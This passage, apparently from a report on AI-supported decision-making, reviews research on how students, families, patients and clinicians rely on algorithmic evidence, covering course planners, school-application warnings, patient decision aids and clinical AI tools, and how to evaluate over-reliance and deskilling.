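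Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens over a term. *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test with 1,625 students who reviewed each other's work in ten courses. For four weeks, an AI prompted students to improve weak reviews. For the next four weeks, some kept the prompts and others lost them. The results suggest that students relied on the prompts instead of learning from them. A self-monitoring checklist partly made up for losing the prompts.

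Lena's unaided task should be a new planning case that gives her the records but no analysis. The evaluator can check whether she considers more than one option, notices which later courses would move, and asks how students who waited did. The university should tell students at the start that some practice sessions will have no assistant, because if it is removed without warning, the test may also measure their annoyance. The university should never remove the assistant just before a real deadline.

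### Why surveys can mislead

Asking students whether they trust the assistant and feel in control may not show whether they really decide, though it would be much easier than testing this directly. People may trust a system just because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis note. In the statistics experiment, people who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. A designer who tried to raise trust scores could therefore have made the errors harder to catch.

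Students' opinions of a system are also a poor measure of what they learn from it. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a mathematics tutor that gave some wrong feedback. Students found the feedback less useful as errors became more common, but their measured learning did not follow the same pattern.

Learners can feel more or less in control than they are. Lena may feel in control because she pressed "accept", although the assistant chose the only plan she looked at. She may also feel that she had no choice after following a university rule, although she had considered every option the rule allowed. Borchers and colleagues warn that surveys of perceived control and records of behaviour may not agree. Since logs can't show whether a learner felt free to refuse, an evaluator should ask the learner directly ("What would have happened if you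 had said no?") and compare the answer with what the software would have done.

### Choices without a right answer

The reliance formulas require a right answer, but a choice of career doesn't have one, and strictly speaking, Lena's choice about statistics doesn't either. Borchers and colleagues suggest judging whether learners can make informed decisions that fit their goals under real constraints. An evaluator could assess this in four ways.

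The evaluator can ask Lena to write down and rank her goals before she talks to the assistant. An adviser who doesn't know what the assistant said can later judge how well her choice fits those goals. The list has to come first because a persuasive assistant could change her goals as well as her choice. A poor fit is a reason to ask her what changed, since she may have learned something that made her reconsider.

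A learner's knowledge of the alternatives is easier to test. With the screen closed, she describes the best option she turned down, what it would have given her, and why she rejected it. If she can't name an alternative, she probably approved a proposal without comparing it with anything.

Regret takes longer to measure and is harder to interpret, because a good decision can turn out badly and people often defend whatever they chose. Six months and two years after the decision, the evaluator could ask each student whether she would decide the same way again given what she knew at the time, and, separately, whether she is happy with the result. The evaluator could then compare how common regret is among students who followed the assistant and among those who didn't.

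The most direct test of real authority is whether different evidence would have changed the choice. Suppose 400 students each choose between careers in public health and insurance in a practice exercise that they know is hypothetical. The evaluator randomly varies which career the evidence favours and which one the AI recommends. These invented results give the share who choose public health:

| | AI recommends insurance | AI recommends public health |
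|---|---|---|
| Evidence favours insurance | 25% | 65% |
| Evidence favours public health | 35% | 75% |

If reversing the AI's recommendation moved students' choices by 40 points and reversing the evidence moved them by 10, the students would be largely following the AI, even if they all said the decision was theirs. This result would need careful interpretation, because a student with a firm goal may sensibly ignore both, and another may believe that the AI knows something that isn't on the screen. Asking students for their reasons would help separate these cases.

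### When to measure, and for whom

An evaluator can measure over-reliance in an afternoon, but a loss of planning skill may take a school term to appear. Borchers and colleagues recommend setting the measurement period before collecting data, which stops an evaluator from picking whichever date makes the system look good.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study of chess clubs. Players who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who received only controlled, automatic help improved by 64%. Students relied too much on the tutor even when they understood that this harmed their progress. Letting Lena control when she gets help may therefore conflict with helping her learn, and only a long test would reveal that conflict.

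Averages can also hide differences between learners. If a group accepts 60% of wrong proposals, each student may accept about 60% of them, or 60% of the students may accept all of them and the rest none. In the statistics experiment, non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less about the subject had larger drops in accuracy when they encountered errors. In an experiment with 266 students, *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) found that AI feedback on demand raised high achievers' physics results without reducing their autonomy, whereas lower achievers became less autonomous. The evaluator should choose the groups to compare in advance and include enough students from each, because small groups will differ by chance.

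### Signs of failure and what to fix

| Sign | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Students accept right and wrong proposals equally often | Give them facts they can check against the case, not more reasons for the proposal |
| Students reject many right proposals | Show how often the assistant has been right, and check whether its proposals ignore their goals |
| Students often abandon a right first choice | Show the evidence for their choice beside the proposal |
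| Students plan worse without the assistant than students who never had it | Offer hints before full plans, and withdraw help gradually |
| Students feel in control, but the recommendation outweighs the evidence | Show the evidence first, and give a recommendation only on request |
| Students can't describe an alternative | Put two or three workable plans on the screen |
| One group misses far more errors | Find out why, then offer that group simpler wording, background teaching or time with an adviser |

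Some of these fixes have been tried only in other settings, and they can have side effects. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that an AI that offered analysis without a recommendation reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance when the AI performed poorly. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2025) found that shorter replies helped learners spot faulty logic. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The evaluator should therefore repeat the whole test after each change, including the unaided task, with new cases and new planted errors.

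## Choosing courses, degrees and colleges with algorithmic evidence

Practice cases can show how students use an assistant, but not how it affects their grades or their chances of getting a college place. Researchers have studied those effects in field experiments on real choices, some with tens of thousands of students. The best-known experiments tested charts and short warnings based on past records or simulations, not conversational AI.

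### Carta and the effect of showing past grades

Carta is a course planner that researchers at Stanford University built from 15 years of transcripts and course evaluations. It shows what grades earlier students got in each course, what share dropped it and how many hours a week they spent on it. Students then choose their courses themselves.

*How a data-driven course planning tool affects college students’ GPA* (Chaturapruek, Dee and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with Carta, a course-planning tool. In one, in 2016, the researchers randomly chose about half of 6,516 undergraduates to receive an email from the registrar and a link to Carta in their enrolment to-do list. The other students could still find and use Carta, and 52% did, compared with 80% of the encouraged group. Grades that autumn were 0.05 standard deviations lower in the encouraged group. The researchers estimated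 that using Carta lowered grades by 0.28 standard deviations among students who used it because of the encouragement. *Instrumenting and supporting college course-selection decision-making processes*, a thesis on Carta, puts the drop at 0.16 grade points, about half the gap between a B+ and a B.

The 0.28 estimate needs some caution, since dividing the 0.05 drop by the 28-point difference in use gives only about 0.18. The method also assumes that the encouragement worked only by getting more students to open Carta, but it led students to start earlier too. The drop was significant among first- and second-year students and among those with below-median grades, but not among the rest.

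Chaturapruek and colleagues tested two explanations, that students had chosen different courses or that they had done worse in the same ones. On eight measures of how difficult or unfamiliar students' courses were, the two groups did not differ significantly. But in 16 of the 20 courses most popular with first-year students, those who had received the encouragement got lower grades. The researchers suggest that generous past grades made students overconfident, so they worked less, though they did not measure effort. In The Stanford Daily's *CARTA use leads to lower grades, Stanford report finds*, one student says he practised French less because he had seen how many people got As.

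The second experiment, with 5,989 students in 2017, varied which panels were open when a student looked at a course. Opening a closed panel took one click. These are the average grades in each group, in standard deviations, compared with students for whom both panels started closed:

| | Workload closed | Workload open |
|---|---|---|
| Past grades closed | 0 | +0.06 |
| Past grades open | −0.01 | −0.02 |

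Overall, opening the grades panel by default lowered students' grades by about 0.05 standard deviations. Showing the workload alone seemed to help, but adding past grades cancelled the benefit. This pattern is tentative because the researchers looked for it after their main test and give conflicting figures for its statistical significance. Students' choice of courses again did not change.

An evaluator who checked only which courses students took would have concluded that Carta had no effect. Lower grades are not necessarily harmful, since a student may gladly accept a slightly lower grade in return for less stress. The result also may not hold elsewhere. Chaturapruek and colleagues cite research at Cornell University in which publishing median grades drew students, especially weaker ones, to leniently graded courses. They also cite a study by Main and Ost in which grade information increased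 effort. Telling Lena that 30% of students fail might frighten her into working harder, whereas telling her that 70% pass might reassure her too much. Her university should therefore track students' results in the course as well as their registrations.

### Warnings about risky school applications

Families in Chile use a national platform to rank the schools they want, and an algorithm assigns places using those rankings, each school's priorities and a lottery. A family that lists too few schools may get no place. Adding a school at the bottom of the list can't reduce a child's chance of getting into one higher up.

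Many families underestimate the risk of getting no place. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) analysed a survey of 48,929 applicants. Those at some risk overestimated their chances of a place by an average of 32 percentage points. The most common reason for not listing more schools was expecting to get into one already on the list.

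From 2017, the platform warned families whose lists were risky. The software used the applications submitted so far or, in the first few days, the previous year's. It drew a random sample as large as the expected number of applicants, gave each applicant a lottery number and ran the assignment. After 500 runs, it could estimate how likely a child with a given priority was to get into each school, and so how likely a list was to produce no place. Suppose a child has a 40% chance at one school and a 25% chance at another. If the chances are independent, the risk of getting neither is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. Adding a third school with an independent 50% chance halves the risk to 22.5%.

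If the estimated risk was above 30%, a message appeared as soon as the family clicked "submit". It explained that many families were applying to the same schools and suggested adding more schools to the list. The family could still submit the list unchanged.

A family with a 31% risk of getting no place is very similar to one with a 29% risk, but only the first got the warning. Arteaga and colleagues therefore measured the warning's effect by comparing about 41,000 applicants within ten points either side of the cut-off. The warning increased the share who added a school by 21.6 percentage points, from about 20%, and the share who got a place at a school on their list by 3.8 points, from about 74%. Among families who added schools because of the warning, the risk of getting no place fell by an average of 15.5 points.

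Those families' children also went to schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more. They were no less likely to take up the place they got, which suggests that they wanted the extra schools. More than half of the reduction in risk came from schools with spare places, so most of the gain did not come at other children's expense.

The personal estimate seems to have been important. In 2016 the ministry had sent general advice, such as that listing more schools improves a child's chances, but it had no significant effect. In a 2021 experiment, a warning about applicants' risk in general had about half the effect of a warning about the family's own risk.

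Forcing families to add schools worked less well. Many applicants had to list at least two. When a child got a place at the second school, families who had added it only because of this rule were 10 percentage points less likely to enrol than families who had listed it voluntarily. The families may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with people not properly researching options they are forced to add.

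### Later trials in other places

In New Haven, Connecticut, the school district emailed applicants about their risk and linked to a simulator where they could try other lists. The warning led 13.8% of those near the cut-off to lengthen their lists, which reduced their risk by 42%.

In *Replicating at Scale* (2025), Arteaga, Elacqua and colleagues tested similar warnings in one region of Peru and one of Ecuador. In Peru in 2022, families who got a WhatsApp warning added an average of 0.35 schools to their lists, almost the same as in Chile. Some families also saw ten nearby schools they had not listed. Among those who opened the report, 24% added one of these schools, compared with 14% of families who did not see the list. Their average risk of getting no place was three points lower.

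The effects in Ecuador were marginal. Because of delivery problems, the team sent WhatsApp messages to only 22% of the targeted families, and these messages linked to a report without stating the warning separately. Families also had fewer schools nearby. The trial can't show which of these differences mattered most, but a good estimate won't help a family that never sees it or has few schools to add.

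College applicants in Chile rank up to ten degree programmes, which admit students based on exam scores and school grades. In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) made a personal website for each early applicant in the 2022 round. Some websites showed past cut-off scores (the scores of the last students admitted). Others also had alerts, which suggested adding "safety" programmes that could admit the student if they might otherwise get no place. If students were almost certain to get their first choice, the alerts suggested considering more ambitious "reach" programmes.

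In 2023 the ministry offered early applicants nationwide a website with alerts and replaced past cut-offs with live ones based on the applications received so far. The researchers sent reminders to a random group to measure the effect of opening the website.

| Increase in percentage points | 2022, past cut-offs | 2022, past cut-offs and alerts | 2023, live cut-offs and alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
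| Changed their list | 1.3 | 1.4 | 11.8 |
| Gained a place, among students who would have had none | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Got a higher choice, among students who would have had a place | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

In 2022, past cut-offs alone led students to change their lists but did not significantly improve their places. With alerts, the share of students without a place who gained one rose from 2.8% to 4.0%. Larroucau and colleagues describe this as a 44% increase, which is correct but makes a small gain sound large. The evidence for this gain was borderline after correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.10), and the difference between the versions with and without alerts could also be due to chance. The evidence was stronger that alerts raised the share of students who got a better place and were still in that programme two years later, from 2.1% to 2.8%.

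The effects in 2023 were larger, but they apply to students who opened the website because of a reminder. That year was also unusual because a new exam scale had made past cut-offs useless.

Warning everyone could also send students to the same programmes. In a simulation based on the 2022 results, warning all early applicants raised the share who gained a place from 3.2% to 3.7%, a smaller benefit than in the experiment. Neilson, who co-wrote all three papers, founded ConsiliumBots, which helped run the warnings, so a trial by an unconnected team would be valuable.

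### When "safer" advice narrows a student's options

More than 40% of American high-school students have access to Naviance, a college-search tool that shows the grades, test scores and admission results of earlier applicants from their own school. *Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching* (Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues, 2023) estimated the tool's effect using differences in when schools adopted it. Among 17,000 high-achieving students, Naviance increased undermatching, which means applying to less selective colleges than a student's record would allow, by more than 50%.

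The display probably contributed to this. It marked the average grades and scores of the students each college had admitted, and a student just below the average could easily mistake it for a minimum. Times Higher Education's *Sharing historic admissions grades ‘has unintended consequences’* explains that about half of successful applicants are below average. The researchers suggest showing how competitive different ranges of grades and scores are instead.

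Missing information can narrow options too. *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale* (Mulhern, 2021) found that students moved towards colleges for which they could see their schoolmates' admissions results, especially where admission looked likely. Naviance, the tool studied, shows a college's results only if enough students from the same school have applied there. If a school seldom sends anyone to selective colleges, the tool may show no data for them, and students may overlook those colleges. Yet Tomkins and colleagues note that Mulhern also found higher attendance at four-year colleges, particularly among lower-income students. The tool may therefore help some students reach college while discouraging others from applying to the most selective ones.

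Without good estimates, students underestimate or overestimate their chances of admission. In Larroucau's surveys, close to 40% of applicants left out the programme they most wanted, and 11% of those would have had some chance of getting in. Others were too optimistic and listed no safe option. These misjudgements were larger among students from public schools and those with lower scores. *Improving College Choice in Centralized Admissions* reports a trial with 32,834 students in one of China's poorest provinces. Guidance based on precise predictions of admission improved the match between students and colleges by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations among those who followed it, without much changing which colleges and majors they preferred.

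Hiding predictions would therefore leave many disadvantaged students worse off. It matters more whether students add a safe option to an ambitious one or replace the ambitious one with it. The Chilean school warning led almost no one to drop a school, and families mostly added new ones at the end of their lists. American students often pay a fee for each application, so they may apply to a safe college instead of an ambitious one. Lena has to choose between taking statistics now and postponing it, so she can't add a safe option.

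Automated messages can also encourage students to aim for harder courses. *The Effects of An Automatic Notification Tool to Increase Participation* describes a 2026 trial of a tool that promoted advanced high-school courses. The tool did not significantly increase Grade 10 outcomes, but students in the groups that had it were 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to plan to take an advanced course in Grade 11. Plans are weaker evidence than enrolment, since students may change their minds or find that a course is full.

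### Early warnings that go to an adviser

In many early-warning systems, the prediction goes to an adviser instead of the student. Harnisher, an adviser to the non-profit DataKind, describes a tool for John Jay College that identifies the students most at risk of not finishing their degrees and recommends when to intervene. The adviser can correct a prediction by asking a student what is going on. But if the student never sees the prediction, she can't dispute it or know why the adviser called.

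An accurate warning helps only if the adviser acts on it, the student responds and the help works. Help can fail even when students take part and are contacted regularly. *When Studying and Nudging Don't Go as Planned*, by Oreopoulos, Patterson and colleagues, describes a programme in which more than 9,000 students at three colleges made a weekly study schedule and then received reminders or coaching by text message. Participation was high, and study time rose slightly at two of the colleges, but credits, grades and retention did not improve. The programme did not use predictions to select students, so it doesn't test early warning.

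The students at highest risk may also not be the ones who would benefit most from help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge (2023)* examines this question with data from an experiment on reminders to renew financial aid, involving over 53,000 college students. Suppose Lena's university has 100 tutoring places, and tutoring lowers the risk of failing from 80% to 75% for one group and from 40% to 20% for another. Assigning places by risk score alone would favor the first group and prevent five failures, while giving them to the second group would prevent 20.

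To test whether predictions help, a university could give two groups of advisers the same number of meetings. One group would choose which students to meet using the software's predictions, and the other would use a simple rule such as low marks. If only the first group got extra meetings, a better result might come from the meetings rather than the predictions.

### Fairness depends on what a prediction is for

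A prediction can be equally accurate for rich and poor students in one sense and make very different mistakes about them in another. Suppose the software flags students with a 60% risk of failing and leaves the rest, who have a 10% risk, unflagged. These estimates are right for both groups, but more lower-income students have the higher risk:

| Of 1,000 students in each group | Lower-income | Higher-income |
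|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged but would pass | 160 | 40 |
| Not flagged but would fail | 60 | 90 |
| Share of those who would pass that the software flags | 23% | 5% |
| Share of those who would fail that the software misses | 20% | 60% |

The university can't judge whether the flag is fair without knowing how it will use the flag. If it offers flagged students free tutoring, the higher-income students who would fail lose most, because the software misses more of them. If it advises flagged students to postpone, the lower-income students who would pass lose most, because they are about five times as likely to get advice they don't need.

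The higher risk may come from conditions the university could change. If lower-income students fail more often because they work long hours or can't pay for tutoring, offering evening classes or free tutoring would address the cause, while advising them to postpone would not.

The benefits of accurate information may also differ by income. In Chile, economically vulnerable families responded to the warning slightly more than others. Their children moved to schools that paid teachers more, but the gain in how much their schools raised test scores was small and uncertain. That gain was large for better-off children. Chaturapruek and colleagues did not compare Carta's effects by race or social class, but they call doing so an essential next step.

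### Language models as course and college advisers

Unlike a pop-up, a language model could ask what a student wants, explain an unfamiliar course and respond to an objection. The platform trials used fixed messages and displays, so they can't show whether a conversation would work better. The PlanGlow study can't show this either, because it did not follow students onto real courses. Borchers and colleagues warn that the assumptions built into course-selection tools matter more as those tools influence longer-term decisions.

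A language model can't work out an applicant's risk from general knowledge, because the risk depends on this year's places and applications. It needs the estimate from the admissions platform. If it can't get one, it should tell the student that the risk is unknown, because a plausible guess could lead her to drop a college that would have admitted her.

A university could test such an adviser by giving every student the same estimates, randomly assigning them to either a plain display or a conversation with the model, and following their choices and results for two years. To check for bias, it could send the model pairs of invented student records that are identical except for family income or school. If the model regularly suggested easier courses for the poorer student, the university would have evidence of unfair steering, which satisfaction surveys would miss. It would need many pairs,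 because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

### Why some evidence helped and some did not

The Chilean school warnings concerned the risk of getting no place, which almost everyone wanted to avoid. Only 12% of surveyed applicants said they would be at least somewhat satisfied with no place, while 69% would be satisfied with the last school on their list. By contrast, a student who sees Carta may reasonably accept lower grades in return for more free time. Lena's choice is more like the Carta student's, since students can disagree about whether a year's delay is worse than a 30% risk of failing.

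The warnings also came while families could still act, and acting was easy. Higher Ed Dive describes a large American trial of college information that left enrolment almost unchanged, with only an extremely small improvement in college quality for Hispanic and African American students. An earlier experiment by Hoxby and Turner, which Research for Action (2026) reviews, was more successful. It gave high-achieving, low-income students application guidance, cost information and a waiver of application fees. The two trials differed in other ways, but the waiver made it cheaper to act on the information. Lena's assistant could also make it easier to act by showing the failure rate before registration closes, next to tutoring places that she can book immediately.

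Finally, the estimates have to be accurate for the current year. Researchers in Chile compared the predicted risk with the risk calculated from the final applications. The two were close, though the predictions were slightly too low for the riskiest lists. A university will find it harder to check Lena's estimate, because her result depends partly on what she does after seeing it. If a warning leads students to get tutoring and fewer of them fail, the estimated risk of failing will look too high even though it was right. If seeing "70% pass" leads them to work less, the estimated risk will look too low. So the university should check its estimates on students who haven't seen them, and separately measure what happens when students do.

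## Patients, clinicians and trainees deciding with AI evidence

A poor decision about statistics may cost Lena a year. A poor medical decision can injure someone, often a person who did not make it. Medicine is therefore a harder test of designs in which AI supplies evidence and a person decides. The test also differs according to who is deciding:

| Who decides | Who bears the harm | Who can stop the decision |
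|---|---|---|
| A patient | The patient | A clinician, who can decline to provide a treatment |
| A qualified clinician | The patient | The patient, by refusing |
| A trainee | The patient | The patient or the trainee's supervisor |

### Decision aids for patients

Many conditions have no single best treatment, because patients differ in how much pain, risk and recovery time they will accept. A patient decision aid, such as a booklet or website, helps them choose. At a minimum, it states the decision to be made, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them. Lena's table of evidence lacked the last of these.

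Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, has pooled the trials of these aids. Its latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 people. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than those who had usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They were probably 75% more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values, though the reviewers were less certain of this.

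Regret did not differ between the groups, so an evaluator who measured only regret would have missed all these gains. Using an aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half. The reviewers' search ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the review can't show whether a chatbot would do better than a booklet.

### Personal predictions about knee surgery

AI can add predictions about the individual patient to a decision aid. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested such an aid with people considering a knee replacement for advanced osteoarthritis at a clinic in Texas. Everyone received information about the treatments. A randomly chosen group also rated how much pain relief they wanted, how ready they were for the recovery and how much surgical risk they would accept.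 Patients in this group then got a report estimating their own chances of improvement and complications, which the surgeon went through with them.

The team repeated the comparison with more patients in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (2025).

| | AI aid, 2021 | Information only, 2021 | AI aid, 2025 | Information only, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
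| Decision quality (out of 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Minutes with the surgeon | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |

Only the differences in decision quality were statistically significant. The decision quality score comes from patients' answers about whether they were offered a choice, how fully the clinician discussed the pros and cons, and whether the clinician asked what they wanted. A surgeon who has to go through a report on these matters will probably score well, so the result is stronger evidence of a better conversation than of a better choice. In the second trial, patients with the AI aid also reported less regret after six to nine months (18 versus 27 out of 100), and more of them got the treatment they had wanted (91% versus 76%).

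Neither trial was large enough to settle whether the aid led more people to have surgery. In the two trials combined, 41 of 170 patients with the aid had surgery (24%), compared with 22 of 160 without it (14%). By a rough check, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if the aid had no effect. However, in the first trial more patients in the AI group had commercial insurance, which may have made surgery easier to get. The aid could also have steered people toward surgery, because it gave a personal prediction for surgery but only general information about exercise, injections and waiting. Lena's assistant similarly has no figures on students who waited.

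More surgery isn't necessarily worse if informed patients want it. Jayakumar and colleagues warn against using such aids to dictate a treatment, and hope later models will also predict the results of non-surgical care.

After six to nine months, knee health averaged 69.5 out of 100 with the AI aid and 47.0 without it. This difference looks too good, since the groups had been only about three points apart at three months. Extra operations can't explain it, because ten more per 100 patients would have raised the average by only five points even if each had raised a patient's score by 50. The researchers suggest that patients with the aid were more engaged and kept to their treatment plans. However, patients knew which group they were in, and both trials took place at one clinic. A different team, led by Bansback, found in one trial that a similar aid improved decisions, mainly by increasing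 knowledge, but in a second trial its results were much like those of usual care.

The two Texas trials cannot show how much the AI contributed, because their comparison groups got neither the prediction nor the questions about preferences. A third group that answered the questions but saw no prediction would have separated the effects of the two.

### Clinicians who check a prediction against their own view

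A clinician can bring more knowledge to the evidence than a patient can. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing software that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians used it with nine babies. To limit each estimate's effect on treatment, the clinicians saw it only after deciding on further care.

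When the software estimated the second baby's risk at 1%, a specialist who was slightly worried asked to see what in the video the estimate was based on. The developers had expected requests for technical explanations instead. The team responded with a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of the video, so that clinicians could replay the worrying stretches and judge for themselves.

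The clinicians disagreed with the software about the eighth baby, whose risk they thought was low and the software put at 76%. The specialist asked herself what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment, on which the baby did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment also rarely changed their minds after judging first, but here the software's estimate at least prompted the specialist to check her judgment.

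That is how evidence should work, though a study of nine babies is too small to show whether it leads to better diagnoses, and this one doesn't report who was right about the eighth baby. The graph shows when the estimated risk rose but not which movement raised it. When clinicians replayed one such stretch, they noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy. But experts looking for a reason may find one in almost any clip, and the software may have reacted to something else.

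### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

Larger trials have tested whether language models help clinicians. An early one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning about written cases, although the model did well on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work with better results, particularly where doctors had been trained to use AI.

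The best evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and alerts the clinician to possible mistakes. Arora and Singhal (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it.

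Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better in a randomised trial. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Experts rated the AI group's notes, recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. Because so few treatments failed in either group, better decisions could not have lowered the failure rate by much.

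Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert:

| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice was definitely or mostly sound | 91.8% |
| The AI's advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% |
| The clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| The clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| The clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| The clinician's response to the advice was not justified | 71.6% |

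The main problem seems to have been that clinicians relied too little on the AI's advice. Some may have had good reasons for not following it that the notes left out, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test. The sample included only 42 unsafe pieces of advice, so the trial is a poor test of whether clinicians reject bad advice.

A smaller trial in Pakistan tested that directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

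Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors (an adjusted difference of 14 points). The average covers six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice did lower their accuracy below its starting level.

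So clinicians can neglect good advice in one setting and accept bad advice in another. The Kenyan tool criticised what a clinician had already written, in a consultation that typically lasted 11 minutes, while the doctors in Pakistan could open a ready-made answer before forming their own. People may resist correction more than an answer they looked for. To test this, a trial would have to vary when clinicians receive the same advice.

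### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which of these tools to regulate as medical devices. Its current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains when software falls outside the legal definition of a device. The software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
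2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails the test remains a device that the FDA can oversee, but it isn't banned. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. The most relevant information should come first, to avoid overload. Software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the information. The FDA generally expects software to offer a list of options, but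 it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends just one when only one is clinically appropriate.

The Norwegian software would count as a device in the United States because it analyses video, however well its graph supports a clinician's judgement. Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Patients have the strongest claim to decide about their own bodies, but the exemption from device regulation depends on expertise that they usually lack.

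The fourth criterion is a sensible design requirement, but a design can meet it even if professionals don't check what they could. The doctors in Pakistan had ordinary references and training in spotting errors, and the planted mistakes still lowered their scores. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to test usability, but a test with planted errors would better show whether professionals rely primarily on the software.

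### Trainees and the supervisor's veto

A trainee doctor needs practice making decisions, but her patient came for treatment, so a supervisor usually keeps a veto. The supervisor knows more, can often step in before a mistake does harm, and has a duty to the patient as well as to the trainee.

This changes what "the learner decides" means. The trainee commits to a diagnosis and a plan and gives her reasons, but the plan takes effect only if the supervisor agrees. In the terms used for Lena's assistant, the trainee makes a proposal. Her authority can then grow with her competence, for example like this:

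| Stage | The trainee | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Proposes a diagnosis and a treatment | Approves or changes the plan before treatment starts |
| Middle | Starts routine treatments herself | Reviews them the same day and can override her |
| Late | Treats most patients alone and asks for help when unsure | Checks a sample of cases |

AI makes it harder to know when to move a trainee to the next stage. A supervisor judges readiness partly by listening to the trainee reason, and a trainee with a chatbot can present a polished argument that she could not have produced herself. She should record her own diagnosis before she opens the AI's, then tell the supervisor what she changed and why. The supervisor should also look at the case before reading the AI's output, because the supervisor's veto adds little protection if both start from the same wrong suggestion.

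Trainees need that protection more than their seniors do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, which fits the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Medical educators have begun to introduce students to this problem before they treat patients, when their mistakes can't hurt anyone. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a purpose-built web application with a chatbot. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues that exposed 111 pre-clinical students to plausible errors.

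### Losing a skill, or never acquiring it

Even good advice can weaken the skill a clinician needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who began using AI to spot adenomas. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards.

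A drop of six points could mean missed cancers, but the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between those periods. The doctors were experienced and had already built the skill, whereas a trainee who has AI from her first day might never build it. Her performance would not show a drop, because she would have no earlier level to fall from, so researchers would need to compare her with trainees who learned without AI.

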